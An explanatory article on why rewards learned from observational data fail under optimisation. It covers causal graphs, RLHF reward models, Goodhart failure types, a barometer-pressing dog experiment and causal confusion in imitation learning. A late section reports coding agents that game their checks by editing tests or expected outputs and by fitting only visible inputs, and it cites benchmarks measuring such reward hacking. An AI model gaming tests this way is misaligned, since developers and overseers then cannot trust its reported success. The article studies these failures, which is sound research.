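# Why rewards learned from observation fail when an agent starts to intervene

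## Observing, intervening, and learning a reward from data

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from data about their choices, instead of using an objective that a programmer writes by hand. Developers use it when the designer's goal is hard to measure or put into words, such as giving a helpful answer to a medical question. They fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to records of human judgements, and then train an agent to score highly. The score is a proxy for the goal, which means it is a measurable quantity that correlated with the goal in past data, and the agent optimises it instead of the goal itself.

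This arrangement runs into an old problem in statistics. Observational data, recorded while someone or something else makes the decisions, show which things occur together. An agent needs to predict what will happen if it acts, and predictions based only on what occurs together can be badly wrong. The theory of causal models defines this difference precisely.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

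A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from Y to Z shows that Y is a direct cause of Z, meaning that changing Y has some effect on Z that does not go through any other variable in the graph. Z is downstream of Y if Y causes it directly or indirectly. Two variables with no arrow between them can still correlate, because a third variable, called a confounder, may cause both. Confounders cause the most problems when they are missing from the data.

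The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days and cannot tell which ones. The deficiency makes her more likely to grab a banana on her way to work, which she does on 90 percent of deficient days and 10 percent of other days. It also causes migraines, at the same two rates. Bananas have no effect on migraines, so the causal graph has only two arrows, from the deficiency to bananas and to migraines.

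Over 1,000 days, Cheryl eats a banana on 260, and 180 of those are deficient days. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65 percent of banana days and only about 12 percent of the rest. Someone reading her diary could reasonably expect a migraine on a day she eats a banana, but giving up bananas would not help her. If a colleague gives her one every morning regardless of her condition, she is still deficient on 20 percent of days, so her migraine rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent. The rate is the same if the colleague takes away every banana.

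The diary reader's figure is the conditional probability $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$, the chance of y among the cases where X happened to equal x. The colleague's figure is $P(Y = y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$, the chance of y when somebody sets X to x from outside. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the second by an operation on the model. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some background factors. To intervene on X, strike out the equation for X, write the constant x in its place, and leave every other equation alone. On the graph, this deletes all the arrows into X and no others. In terms of probabilities, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, and the intervention drops the factor for X. With k for the deficiency, b for the banana and m for the migraine:

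$$P(k, b, m) = P(k)\,P(b \mid k)\,P(m \mid k) \quad\text{becomes}\quad P(k, m \mid \mathrm{do}(b)) = P(k)\,P(m \mid k).$$

The banana has dropped out of the right-hand side, which is why both of the colleague's policies end at 26 percent.

The average of Y among cases where X is observed to equal x is sometimes the same as the average of Y after setting X to x. Pearl derives the simplest case, in which Y depends on X and on background factors $u_Y$, through $y = f(x, u_Y)$, and those factors are independent of X. Observing that X equals x then gives no information about $u_Y$, so the two averages are equal. Deciding X by a coin toss guarantees this independence, which is why trials are randomised.

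Good records can sometimes substitute for a coin toss. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains that observing X and setting X give the same probabilities after conditioning on all of X's direct causes. On Cheryl's deficient days, the migraine rate is 90 percent with or without a banana. A reader who knew which days were deficient could average the rates for deficient and other days, weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, and recover the 26 percent. The back-door criterion is less demanding, requiring only a set of variables that includes no effects of X and blocks every path that enters X through an arrow. Estimating the answer from data also requires overlap, meaning that every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring.

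However, one must already know, or assume, the graph. No amount of data on symptoms and diseases settles whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Pearl adds that a larger sample does not make a conclusion less sensitive to its causal assumptions, though it often does for the other assumptions statisticians make.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to learn from people, and it doesn't use a reward. A developer records what an expert observed and did, then trains a policy to predict the action from the observation. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. For recorded pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, training typically maximises $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$, where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. This is ordinary supervised learning,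 as is a language model's first round of fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce answers that people have written. One weakness is that the data may omit a cause of the expert's actions. Schulte and Poupart describe a driver who reacts partly to the tail light of the car in front, while the learner's data contain only positions and speeds. The tail light is then a hidden common cause of the driver's actions and of how the drive went.

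Cloning also requires someone to produce the ideal behaviour. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a perfect one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Annotators can also provide ratings, critiques and demonstrations, but according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), comparison labels remain the typical data for fitting reward models in standard RLHF.

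To turn these verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and says that a judge prefers i to j with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then rewrites the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any real number. For a prompt x and responses y and y′ this gives

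$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent.

The reward model $r_\theta$ is commonly a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Fitting it means choosing the parameters θ that make the recorded verdicts most probable, or equivalently minimising

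$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^w) - r_\theta(x, y^\ell)\big)$$

over all recorded pairs, with $y^w$ the winner and $y^\ell$ the loser. Each update widens the gap between winner and loser, and does so most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Only differences count. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares the textbook's title, point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

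Developers then test the model on comparisons held out from fitting. They usually measure accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the annotator's preferred response the higher score. These pairs normally come from the same pool as the pairs used for fitting, with responses from the same generators. So high accuracy is good evidence that the model predicts labels for responses like those already collected, but much weaker evidence that it does so for other kinds of responses.

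In the last step, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over prompts, measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The coefficient τ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits how far the search goes but does not correct the reward model's score.

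### Why the search is an intervention

Something other than the new policy, perhaps an earlier model or a human writer, produced the responses that the annotators labeled. The search puts the new policy in its place. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this a policy intervention and write it do(π). It replaces the rule that set the action with π and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The action may still depend on what the agent observes, but no longer on anything else the previous decision-maker knew.

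Their clinic example shows how an agent can choose the worse treatment by relying on observed success. Patients' ages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a rescaled range. Physicians give treatment A to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment B to everyone younger. A patient on A recovers if younger than 0.4, and a patient on B recovers if younger than 0.4 − Δ, for some positive Δ below 0.4. Treatment A is thus at least as good for every patient and better for some. If Δ is 0.2, nobody on A recovers in the clinic's records, because they are all aged 0.8 or over, while 25 percent of those on B do. An agent that ranks the treatments by their recorded success will prescribe B to everybody and achieve 20 percent recovery, when A would have achieved 40 percent. Testing on held-out clinic records would not reveal the mistake, because B is associated with recovery in those records too.

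Reinforcement learning may avoid this problem when the agent learns from its own exploration. Schulte and Poupart argue that such an agent has access to the causes of its own actions, so no hidden confounder ties those actions to the reward, and its conditional probabilities are already causal. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) similarly treats logged data as interventional if the policy that collected them used no information beyond what the learner has.

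The argument is sound, but in RLHF it applies only to the score, not to the quality of the responses. In most reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward, but here the fitted model supplies it, so the agent learns accurately by trial and error how its responses affect the score. When the old policy would seldom have produced a response, whether a high score still indicates that the response is good depends on how the model generalises from the old comparisons.

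### Misreading the label, and the label as an effect

The score can diverge from the goal for two reasons. The reward model may learn the wrong cause of the annotator's label, or the label may itself be only an effect of the goal, one that good behaviour tends to produce but other things can produce too.

Liu and colleagues explain comparison data with an example that shows how a reward model can misread a preference. It comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the responses of several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that its information ran only to its last update, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer and more cautious. This label is consistent with a preference for any of those qualities. If they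 occur together throughout the dataset, a model that scores answers by length will predict the labels about as well as one that scores them by correctness. The difference will become apparent only when a policy starts producing long answers that are wrong.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, frame preference learning causally, with the prompt and pair of responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. They warn that reward models that rely on statistical association alone tend to learn features that merely correlate with the label instead of those that influenced the annotator. They also give conditions, including overlap and no hidden confounders, under which the observed association between texts and labels equals the causal effect of the texts on the labels.

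If those conditions hold and the fit is perfect, the reward model predicts exactly how the annotator would label any response, including responses nobody has written yet. But the guarantee covers only the effect of the text on the label. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with the gauge on an espresso machine. The gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but if somebody breaks it and forces the reading to zero, the pressure stays the same, because the reading is an effect of the pressure and doesn't influence it. Predicting the reading better doesn't help someone who wants pressure in the boiler, because even a perfect model of the reading would predict the forced zero too.

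Human labels are a milder case than the gauge. Improving an answer usually makes an annotator more likely to prefer it, so the agent can raise the label by doing what the designer wanted. But there can also be a causal route from the agent's action to the label that bypasses the designer's goal, such as a confident tone that makes a wrong answer look right. An agent trained to maximise the label will use whichever route raises it more easily, even if the label is modelled perfectly. The resulting failure is usually called causal Goodhart.

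In principle, a developer can tell the two faults apart by showing the optimised responses to the original annotators. If the annotators dislike responses that the reward model scored highly, the model predicted their judgments incorrectly. If they approve of responses that do not serve the goal, the labels are at fault, and more labels of the same kind will not help.

The next subject is the label as an effect of the goal, which comes up again with causal diagrams of agents' incentives, where the agent may be able to influence the process that produces its reward. Most of the topics in between concern misreading: imitators that rely on a correlate of the expert's action, rewards that pass the held-out test but fail under optimisation, and the limits of passively collected preferences. Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence are also a case of misreading, though the error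 concerns the origin of an action and need not involve a label. Collecting data by intervention is mainly a remedy for misreading. An experiment that varies texts and records labels can establish what annotators respond to, but it measures the goal only if somebody finds a better way to observe the goal.

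## When the proxy is an effect of the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers many ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. An annotator's label can fail in one particular way because it is an effect of the quality it stands for, and it helps to distinguish this failure from the others.

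### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts the failures by mechanism and illustrates each with height and basketball. In regressional Goodhart, taller people tend to play better, but a coach who recruits the tallest applicant will usually miss the best player because other things matter too. If the proxy is the goal plus noise, a very high proxy value probably contains a lot of noise, so the goal is lower than the proxy suggests. Choosing the highest proxy value still gives the best expected result. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as hopeful players who lie about their height.

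In causal Goodhart, acting on a proxy breaks its correlation with the goal because the proxy does not cause the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up the sport. Practice improves their skill but doesn't make them taller, because height helps to cause skill and not the reverse. The correlation can be real before the intervention. It may exist because the goal causes the proxy, as in this example, or because something else causes both.

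Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the types more formally. They call anyone who tries to steer a system a regulator. Their regulator cannot see how well each possible state serves the goal, so it keeps only the states whose metric reaches some threshold. Regressional and extremal failure can arise from this filtering alone. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and they distinguish three kinds according to what the regulator changes.

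A regulator might intervene on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose pupils' results on two tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, results on both tests may improve, but the correlation will probably weaken, since whatever remains now comes from other factors. The intervention need not harm the goal. The main problem is that the regulator can no longer rely on the metric to guide later interventions.

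The regulator can also change an intermediary, a variable on the causal chain from the goal to the metric. A pupil's knowledge determines the answers she writes down, and those answers determine her score. If a teacher whispers the answers to her, her score rises but no longer depends on what she knows. Alternatively, the regulator can set the metric directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. A teacher does this by altering the grades in the register.

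This failure can occur even when the agent fully understands the system. For example, a regulator who understands wind perfectly can still put up so many windmills in one area that the old wind-speed figures for that area are no longer accurate.

The classification depends on who intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant count the altered grades as causal failure only if the teacher is the regulator. If the regulator instead rewards another agent by the metric, and that agent raises it through a cause that was previously hidden or constant, they call this a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly invented story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant list the effect among the adversarial failures but describe its mechanism as metric manipulation. A policy that maximises a reward model fits this description well, whether or not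 one calls the policy an adversary.

### Selecting a high score and causing one

Garrabrant gives a test for telling causal failure from the rest: it disappears if one merely samples a world in which the proxy is high, instead of making the proxy high. A worked example shows how much depends on this. Oliver Braganza, interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) about his research on proxy failure, points out that pupils or teachers may find ways to raise test scores without raising knowledge. Suppose that in a school's past records each pupil's score S is knowledge K plus drilling in the test's format D, all measured from the average. Knowledge has a standard deviation of 10. Drilling is independent of it and has a standard deviation of only 1, because no teacher did much more of it than any other. The variance of the score is then 100 + 1 = 101, and

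$$\mathrm{corr}(S, K) = \frac{100}{10\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.995, \qquad \text{slope of } K \text{ on } S = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

Each extra point of score predicts 0.99 extra points of knowledge. Few real measures are this good.

Now a developer gives a tutoring agent ten hours with an average pupil and tells it to maximise her score. An hour of teaching adds 1 point to her knowledge and therefore 1 to her score. An hour of drilling adds 3 to her score and nothing to her knowledge. The agent drills for all ten hours. It would do the same if told to maximise her predicted knowledge, because predicted knowledge is 0.99 times the score.

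| | Score | Knowledge predicted from the score | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil from the records who scored 30 above average | +30 | +29.7 | +29.7 on average |
| Average pupil after ten hours of drilling | +30 | +29.7 | 0 |
| Average pupil after ten hours of teaching | +10 | +9.9 | +10 |

The regression's prediction is correct for a pupil who already had a high score, but when the agent has raised the score, the whole predicted gain is an error. Regressional failure accounts for only the missing 0.3 points in the first row.

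The error appears before the amount of drilling becomes extreme. Twenty minutes of drilling adds one point, which is an ordinary amount in the records, and the regression already predicts 0.99 points of knowledge that the pupil doesn't gain. Extremal failure therefore doesn't explain the error, even though ten hours of drilling is thirty standard deviations away from past practice.

Much of the recent formal work on the strength of Goodhart's law concerns selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation by looking only at cases where the metric exceeds a threshold m, and then letting m grow. Let the goal and the discrepancy between metric and goal be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, they show that the expected goal among the selected cases grows like

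$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

With the school's numbers (a = 100, b = 1, c = 0), the coefficient is 100/101, the same 0.99 as before. The correlation weakens as the threshold rises. It is about 0.94 among pupils more than three standard deviations above the average score, and it goes to zero in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because expected knowledge still rises with the threshold.

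Selection can also go badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Normally distributed errors do little damage. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, metric and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers, and maximising the metric harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which large errors go together with low values of the goal, so raising the selection threshold drives the expected goal towards its minimum even though nobody intervenes.

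So the tutor's case is benign under selection partly because its numbers are well behaved. But a theorem about selection doesn't cover an agent that sets the metric directly, and none of these results applies to the drilled pupil. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning from variables without accounting for their causal structure can misalign the proxy with the goal. They analyze ordinary confounding, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure they adapt from earlier work.

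### Paths around the goal

A downstream proxy doesn't have to fail. Write a for the agent's action, K for the goal, S for the proxy, and N for everything else that affects the proxy. Suppose every causal path from the action to the proxy runs through the goal. The action then has no influence on N, so

$$S(a) = f\big(K(a),\, N\big).$$

Suppose also that more of the goal never lowers the proxy. With N unchanged, an action that doesn't raise K can't raise S, so any action that raises S must also raise K. Such a proxy is safe in the sense that the agent can raise it only by doing what the designer wanted. It can still be a crude guide to how much good an action does. For example, a test with a maximum mark gives no credit for anything a pupil learns after reaching it.

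The tutor's situation differs because its action also reaches the score through drilling:

$$S(a) = K(a) + D(a).$$

Drilling is a path around the goal, a causal path from the agent's action to the proxy that does not pass through the goal. An agent that maximises S will spend every hour on drilling, because each hour of drilling adds 3 to S and each hour of the alternative adds only 1.

A past correlation between test scores and knowledge doesn't show whether maximising the score will increase knowledge. Two schools could have identical records, with a correlation of 0.995 in both. In one, the head teacher keeps the old test papers in a safe, so the tutor can only teach. In the other, the tutor has the papers. The correlation is the same because it reflects what earlier teachers did, not what the tutor can do. Ten hours of maximising the score adds 10 points of knowledge in the first school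 and none in the second.

The better proxy can even have the weaker correlation with the goal. Suppose the marks in an oral examination have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 and correlate with knowledge at only 0.71. If nobody can drill for the examination, an agent that maximises the expected mark will still spend all ten hours teaching.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the interventions it will guide. For the tutor, that would mean letting it work with a few pupils and then measuring their knowledge without using the proxy.

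A proxy that is a cause of the goal, rather than an effect, can fail when the agent's action also affects the goal by routes that bypass the proxy. The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet nail factories whose planners judged them by the number of nails, and which made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails does contribute to their economic value, but so do size and strength. Raising the number does no harm as long as the other two don't change.

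Neth analyses this kind of trade-off in *Against Proxy Optimization*, building on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In one example, total value is happiness x plus beauty y, and limited resources impose the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An agent that starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, total value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The happiness is real in both cases, and any loss comes from the beauty the agent gave up, whereas the drilled pupil's 30 points reflect no knowledge.

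### When gaming costs more than improving

A downstream proxy is safe if the agent can raise it only through the goal, but this condition isn't necessary. If an hour of drilling old papers added only half a point to the score, and an hour of teaching added more, the tutor would teach even with the old papers available.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) analyses this for a closely related problem, strategic classification, in which people learn the rule by which somebody will judge them and change their behaviour to suit it. The paper models each change as an intervention with a cost to the person who makes it. The rule incentivises improvement if people's responses to it raise, on average over the population, the quality it is supposed to detect. Otherwise it incentivises gaming.

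The paper's running example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. If skilled engineers are simply more likely to contribute, an applicant who contributes more to get the job doesn't become more skilled. But if contributing builds skill, the same filter leads applicants to become better engineers. The company's records may look the same in both cases.

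A rule that rewards only an effect of a quality can still improve the quality under some cost functions. Let X be a cause of the quality Y, and let Z be an effect of it, with Y equal to X plus noise and Z equal to Y plus noise. The rule gives one unit of reward for each unit of Z. Suppose that changing X by $a_x$ and Z by $a_z$ costs $\tfrac12(a_x^2 - 2a_x a_z + 2a_z^2)$, one of the cost functions that the analysis allows. Raising Z alone by one unit costs 1, but raising both X and Z by one unit costs only 0.5. The best response is to raise both by one, which also raises Y by one, so checking only whether the rule relies on a cause or an effect would reject a rule that produces improvement.

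So a designer who cannot block the causal path that bypasses the goal needs to know both the agent's costs for the alternatives and the causal structure. Miller and colleagues prove that the causal knowledge is unavoidable. Suppose a procedure takes past data and a cost function, and always either returns a rule that incentivises improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose also that it is given two variables with a causal link of unknown direction, that the second is the quality to improve, and that the costs are set so that people will change only the first. If the first causes the second, improvement is possible and the procedure must return a rule. If the second causes the first, changing the first cannot affect the second, and the procedure must report that no rule exists. Its answer therefore reveals the direction of the link, and running it once for each link recovers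 the whole causal graph.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some way of setting the cause improves the effect on average, which holds for a broad class of models. Since observational data cannot in general show which way an arrow points, anyone who reliably designs good incentives must get causal knowledge elsewhere, perhaps from experiments or from knowing the subject. Miller and colleagues say that this is a reason to expect failure without causal analysis, but that it doesn't prevent anyone from doing the analysis.

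*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) treats the same point as a learning problem. Earlier methods assumed that true outcomes stay fixed when people change their features. Without that assumption, the learner has to predict both how people will respond to its rule and how their responses will change the outcomes.

### A dog and a barometer

The tutor is a thought experiment, but Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulated world to test whether standard algorithms would make this kind of causal mistake. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. Air pressure, which it cannot see, is high or low with equal probability in each period. High pressure produces a high barometer reading 90 percent of the time and sunshine in the next period 90 percent of the time. Low pressure produces a low reading and rain with the same probabilities.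 The dog gets a reward of 8 for walking in the sun without its coat and 4 for walking in the rain with it. Wearing the coat in the sun or going without it in the rain gives a reward of −8. The dog can also stay in for a period, for a reward of −1, and press a button that makes the next reading high, whatever the pressure.

Pressure is thus a confounder of the reading and the weather. The button acts on the reading alone, and Ashton accordingly classes the case as metric manipulation. After a genuine high reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.9. After a press, it is high with probability 0.5, as it would have been anyway. Hence

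$$P(\text{sun} \mid \text{high reading}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

$$P(\text{sun} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{high reading})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 after a genuine high reading and nothing after a press. A dog that presses whenever the reading is low starts with a high reading half the time. The other half of the time, it loses 1 for a walk worth nothing on average, so it expects 0.5 × 5.12 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.06. A dog that waits for a genuine high reading expects 4.12, the solution to V = 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (V − 1). A dog that puts its coat on whenever the reading is low expects 3.48, which is also more than the dog that presses.

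Ashton trained two widely used algorithms ten times each. DQN (deep Q-network) stores past experience and uses it to estimate the value of each action in each state. A2C, an actor-critic method, learns only from experience gathered with its current policy. All ten DQN dogs learned to press the button and averaged 2.05, while all ten A2C dogs learned to wait and averaged 4.15, both very close to the calculated values.

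When Ashton made the pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven, so DQN was not simply the weaker learner. In a second experiment with hidden pressure, the pressure tended to persist from one period to the next. A2C again found the best strategy every time and averaged 3.58, while all the DQN dogs still pressed the button and averaged 0.87.

Ashton hypothesizes that DQN failed for two reasons. First, its stored experience mixes genuine high readings with ones the dog produced. Second, it is an off-policy method, meaning that it estimates the value of policies other than the one it is following, so pressing may get credit for rewards that came from not pressing. He ran no experiment to distinguish these from other explanations.

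A simpler possible cause is the description of the state, which includes the reading but not whether the dog has just pressed the button. Suppose the dog picks its four actions at random while collecting experience. About 40 percent of the high readings in its memory will then follow a press, and going out without a coat at a high reading will average 0.6 × 5.12, or about 3.07. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With Ashton's discount factor of 0.95, pressing at a low reading therefore appears to be worth −1 + 0.95 × 3.07, or 1.92. Going out with the coat appears to be worth 1.84 and waiting only 1.37, so the dog presses the button.

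That does not reconstruct Ashton's runs, because DQN's choices don't stay random and pressing beats the coat by only a thin margin. Its margin over waiting is more informative. Pressing always leads to a high reading, while waiting does so only half the time, so if all high readings look alike, pressing looks better than waiting. If the state included the last action, the dog could learn that a high reading after a press has no special value, and it would have no reason to press.

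This explanation overlaps with Ashton's, who also notes that the stored experience leaves out earlier actions. Running DQN, with its replay and off-policy updates intact, on a state that recorded the press would distinguish the two explanations. In the published version, Ashton concedes that adding past states and actions may solve the problem, but he argues that real applications will almost certainly have hidden variables whose effects can last for any length of time, so no fixed amount of history is sure to be enough. That seems right, though it makes the dog an example of a badly described state more than of a flaw peculiar to off-policy learning. A2C may have avoided the problem because it can credit a press with the rewards that follow over several steps, including the disappointing walk.

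The result also limits Schulte and Poupart's reassurance about agents that learn from their own exploration. The dog's average for walking without a coat at a high reading is accurate for the mixture of readings in its memory, but wrong for a reading that the dog has just produced.

### Are such errors easily avoided?

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He wrote that most AI doesn't act in environments where it would be a problem, and that in those environments the errors "are easily avoided". He suggested choosing among existing options by their proxy values instead of changing those values. Where that is impossible, he would infer the causal structure statistically and check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it.

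Choosing among existing options works where it is possible. A developer can draw several answers from an unchanged language model and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves only the regressional and extremal problems. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the model that writes the answers. The causal check, taken literally, would also reject every proxy that is an effect of the goal, since test scores don't cause knowledge and an annotator's approval doesn't make an answer correct. It is more useful to ask whether the agent can raise the proxy without advancing the goal, but the theorem by Miller and colleagues suggests that statistics on past data will often not be enough to tell.

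Manheim disagreed with the remark in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. He argued that inferring causes is hard even with randomised trials, and that deployed systems had avoided the problem because people used their own causal understanding to choose which actions the systems could take. He also argued that toy worlds would not reveal the problem, because their designers specify them too well. He expected it to appear once developers fully deployed agents with access to complex environments. Ashton's dog example is a small counterexample to his claim about toy worlds, though Ashton designed it to contain the problem.

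Coding agents now provide a more serious case. Developers often judge a program by whether it passes a set of tests, and passing is an effect of correctness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways that agents pass without writing a correct program. Some change the tests or the expected outputs, which is direct metric manipulation. Others write code that handles only the sample inputs they can see.

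*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, from small parsers to operating system kernels. The agents develop their programs against visible tests of individual features, and hidden tests then check whether the features work together in realistic use. At the 90th percentile, the gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Some of this gap may not be causal failure. An agent that honestly tries to write a correct program can also fit the visible tests too closely, and Garrabrant counts much overfitting as extremal failure. Editing the tests is clearer evidence of causal failure.

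The dog loses reward because it misunderstands its world, so a better learner would stop pressing. The tutor, or an agent that rewrites a test, need not misunderstand anything. It gets exactly the reward that the designer set up, and a better understanding of cause and effect would help it find more ways to get that reward. Garrabrant may well be right that capable agents easily avoid the dog's kind of mistake, but greater capability can make the effects of the designer's mistake worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its own formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capability is limited enough, some proxy can still do better than the status quo.

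More capable models don't always cheat more, however. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking, meaning cheating to satisfy the measure of success, in all three of the proprietary coding agents it examined. Across a wider set of models, those that solved more problems mostly cheated less often, although the analysis could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, compares how often 20 current models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan reported rates ranging from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A spread that wide suggests that developers can do a good deal about the problem, though it is hard to reconcile with calling the problem "easily avoided".

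## Causal confusion in imitation learning

A cloned policy copies an expert and has no score to maximise, so it gains nothing by manipulating a measurement. It can still mistake cause and effect by relying on something that accompanied the expert's action in the recordings instead of what prompted it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named this error causal misidentification, though later papers tend to call it causal confusion.

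### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues describe two networks with the same architecture that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network's input is the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the masked input drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

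This rule can be very accurate on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 500 frames of video, for 50 frames at a time, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver on only two of the 500 frames. It misses the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and it brakes in the first frame after braking ends, when the light is still on. The rule is therefore 99.6 percent accurate, and would be equally accurate on similar held-out recordings. A network that relied on the view of the road and misjudged one frame in a hundred would score lower. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start and the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

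The causal graph shows where the correlation comes from. The previous state and action, together labeled Z, have arrows to every variable in the present state X, including the pedestrian in front of the car and the light on the dashboard. Only the variables that the expert responds to, such as the pedestrian, have arrows to the expert's action A. The light has no arrow to A, which makes it a nuisance variable, an input that correlates with the label but does not cause it.

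The brake light correlates with the expert's braking because Z, the previous state and action, is a confounder that affects both. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago made the driver brake then, which switched on the light, and is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. When the clone takes over, its own actions enter Z, and the light no longer reflects what an expert would have done.

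### Why the clone needs the true causes

A clone will meet states that arose differently from those in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues model any such change as an intervention on X, so the clone must estimate $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ correctly to handle it. Setting X deletes the arrows from Z into X. Switching the dashboard light on and off by hand would not change the expert's braking, whereas putting a pedestrian in the road would.

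"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proves that a learner whose causal model gives the right $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ for every state and action must have the right graph. With the arrows into X deleted, a state variable is independent of the action exactly when it has no arrow to the action. If the learner's model and the expert's give the same probabilities, the same variables are independent of the action in both, so both have the same arrows. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

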